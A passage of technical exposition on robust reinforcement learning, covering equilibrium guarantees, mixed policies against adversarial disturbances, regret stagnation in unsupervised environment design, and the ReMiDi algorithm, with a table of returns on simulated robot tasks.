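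An approximate equilibrium still gives a worst-case guarantee. If neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategies, the protagonist is guaranteed at least its current value minus $\epsilon$, and no policy can guarantee more than the protagonist's current value plus $\epsilon$. The protagonist's worst-case value is therefore within $2\epsilon$ of the maximin value.

Researchers often freeze a policy and train a new adversary against it, but this gives only a lower bound on $\epsilon$. If the new adversary lowers the return from 1,000 to 700, $\epsilon$ is at least 300. If it finds no successful attack, one may still exist. The test also doesn't show whether a different protagonist could do better.

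Even an exact equilibrium guarantees nothing under conditions outside the specified set, such as the altered friction in the tests by Vinitsky and colleagues. Success in those tests is evidence about transfer, but it does not follow from the theorem.

#### No guarantee

Active domain randomization has no comparable theorem, and its samplers can miss consistently bad behaviour. If a robot lies still, its trajectory is nearly the same whatever the strength of its motors, so the discriminator has little difference to detect. The samplers' objective does not discourage this policy, although the agent's rewards do.

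Training on a fixed distribution gives a weak guarantee. Suppose a designer samples uniformly from $n$ levels and some policy is optimal in all of them. Then any policy whose average value is within $\epsilon$ of the best has regret of at most $n\epsilon$ in each level. With 1,000 levels and $\epsilon=0.01$, this limit is 10, which is useless if returns lie between 0 and 1. Active domain randomization lacks even this guarantee because its distribution keeps changing.

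### Why fixed policies may not form an equilibrium

In a pure equilibrium, each player uses a single deterministic policy. Such an equilibrium may not exist, because an opponent can exploit a predictable choice. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proves that when an adversary's actions combine with the agent's, the agent's optimal policy is in general random.

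Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for an obstacle. It chooses a steering command $a$ between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right), the adversary chooses $b$ from the same range, and the reward is the distance by which the vehicle moves to either side:

$$|0.75a+0.25b|$$

If the vehicle always goes right, the adversary steers left and the reward is 0.5, and no deterministic choice guarantees more. But the vehicle can get at least 0.75 against any single $b$ it knows in advance. A pure equilibrium would require these two values to be equal, so none exists.

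A policy that chooses hard left or hard right with equal probability earns an average reward of 0.75 whatever the adversary does. A standard Gaussian policy cannot represent this random choice, nor can it produce a steady wind from a random direction.

Standard minimax theorems guarantee an equilibrium when the payoff is concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's. The vehicle's reward is not concave, because steering straight ahead is worse than steering to either side. Randomizing solves this by making the expected reward linear in the probabilities.

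The return in a robust MDP is not both concave in the agent's policy and convex in the transition probabilities, as a minimax theorem would require. Grand-Clément instead applies a minimax theorem to the Bellman update for one state at a time. For fixed future values, this update is linear in the agent's action probabilities and, separately, in the transition probabilities. This works only because rectangularity lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities separately in each state.

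For environment design, Beukman and colleagues note that a finite game always has a Nash equilibrium, though it may have to be mixed. Continuous tasks need further conditions to guarantee one.

PAIRED has an additional difficulty because the minimax-regret theorem of Dennis and colleagues treats the antagonist and the adversary as one player. In the two T-shaped mazes that the agent cannot tell apart, the minimax-regret policy is to turn at random. The adversary must switch unpredictably between the mazes to keep the protagonist to this policy. The antagonist must always turn correctly, but it cannot see which maze it is in.

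The adversary and the antagonist would therefore need to share a random signal hidden from the protagonist. PAIRED gives them no such signal, so no equilibrium in these mazes can meet the theorem's conditions. In practice, PAIRED estimates regret from the antagonist's best episode. This partly avoids the problem, because an antagonist that turns at random will usually find the goal in at least one episode, whichever maze it is in.

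### What minimax regret leaves undecided

Once a policy's maximum regret across levels is as low as possible, the minimax regret objective does not reward improvement on other levels. Beukman and colleagues call this failure regret stagnation. At equilibrium, the adversary cannot gain by changing the levels it offers, so the agent may never train on levels where its regret is lower but still avoidable.

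A policy that turns at random in the T-mazes can fail in every ordinary maze and still satisfy minimax regret. Savage's admissibility principle rules out this policy, because one that acts the same in the T-mazes but solves the ordinary mazes does at least as well in every maze and better in some. But training against a regret adversary does not enforce that principle.

Stagnation cannot occur if one policy can be optimal in every level, because any remaining regret is then avoidable. Beukman and colleagues confirmed this in a small game, where regret training reached zero regret in every level when each level looked different to the agent. When pairs of levels looked the same, regret training trained the agent almost only on the pair with the most unavoidable regret, and the agent did not reach the lowest possible regret on the others.

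In a larger test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Some levels showed the correct lever and gave a reward of 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. The rest hid the answer and multiplied these rewards by ten. Guessing in a hidden level earns −9.7 on average when 10 is possible, so its regret is 19.7. Regret in a visible level is at most 2. With exact regret scores, Robust PLR trained the agent almost only on hidden levels. The agent learned to guess as well as possible in those levels but failed in the levels that showed the answer.

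#### Repeating the rule on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which applies the rule repeatedly:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the levels that the adversary uses against it.
2. Keep the policy's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that could arise in those levels.
3. Minimise the largest regret over the remaining levels by changing the policy only in other situations.
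4. Repeat until the adversaries have used every level.

The final policy still satisfies minimax regret because each round leaves regret unchanged in the levels from earlier rounds and cannot increase the largest regret over the rest. However, the policy may not perform as well as possible in the remaining levels, because it must keep its old behaviour while a new level looks like an earlier one.

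Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a separate buffer of levels for each round. Agents trained with it chose perfectly among the visible levers and guessed as well as Robust PLR agents among the hidden ones. They also tested ReMiDi on four simulated robots. In some levels, the robot had to walk while the level scaled its motor commands. In others, it had to guess an arbitrary hidden action, for a large reward or penalty. The table gives average returns over ten seeds when the trained robots walked without disturbances.

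| Training | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR (regret) | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Robust PLR (maximin) | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The maximin agents also failed because they trained mainly on the unobservable action, so switching from regret to worst-case value would not have solved the problem.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have high unavoidable regret, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that practical regret estimates are inaccurate, so training concentrates less on the levels with the highest true regret. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also needs to know whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which was easy to compute in these tasks but may not be elsewhere.

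Training on some random levels would be a simpler way to keep the agent practising ordinary mazes, but Robust PLR stops training on them to preserve its minimax-regret guarantee. Jiang and colleagues' bound suggests that a small share might be acceptable. With returns between −1 and 1, making 5% of the training levels random would raise the limit on the largest regret by at most 0.2 at an equilibrium. How much the agent would learn from these levels depends on how often random generation produces useful ones.
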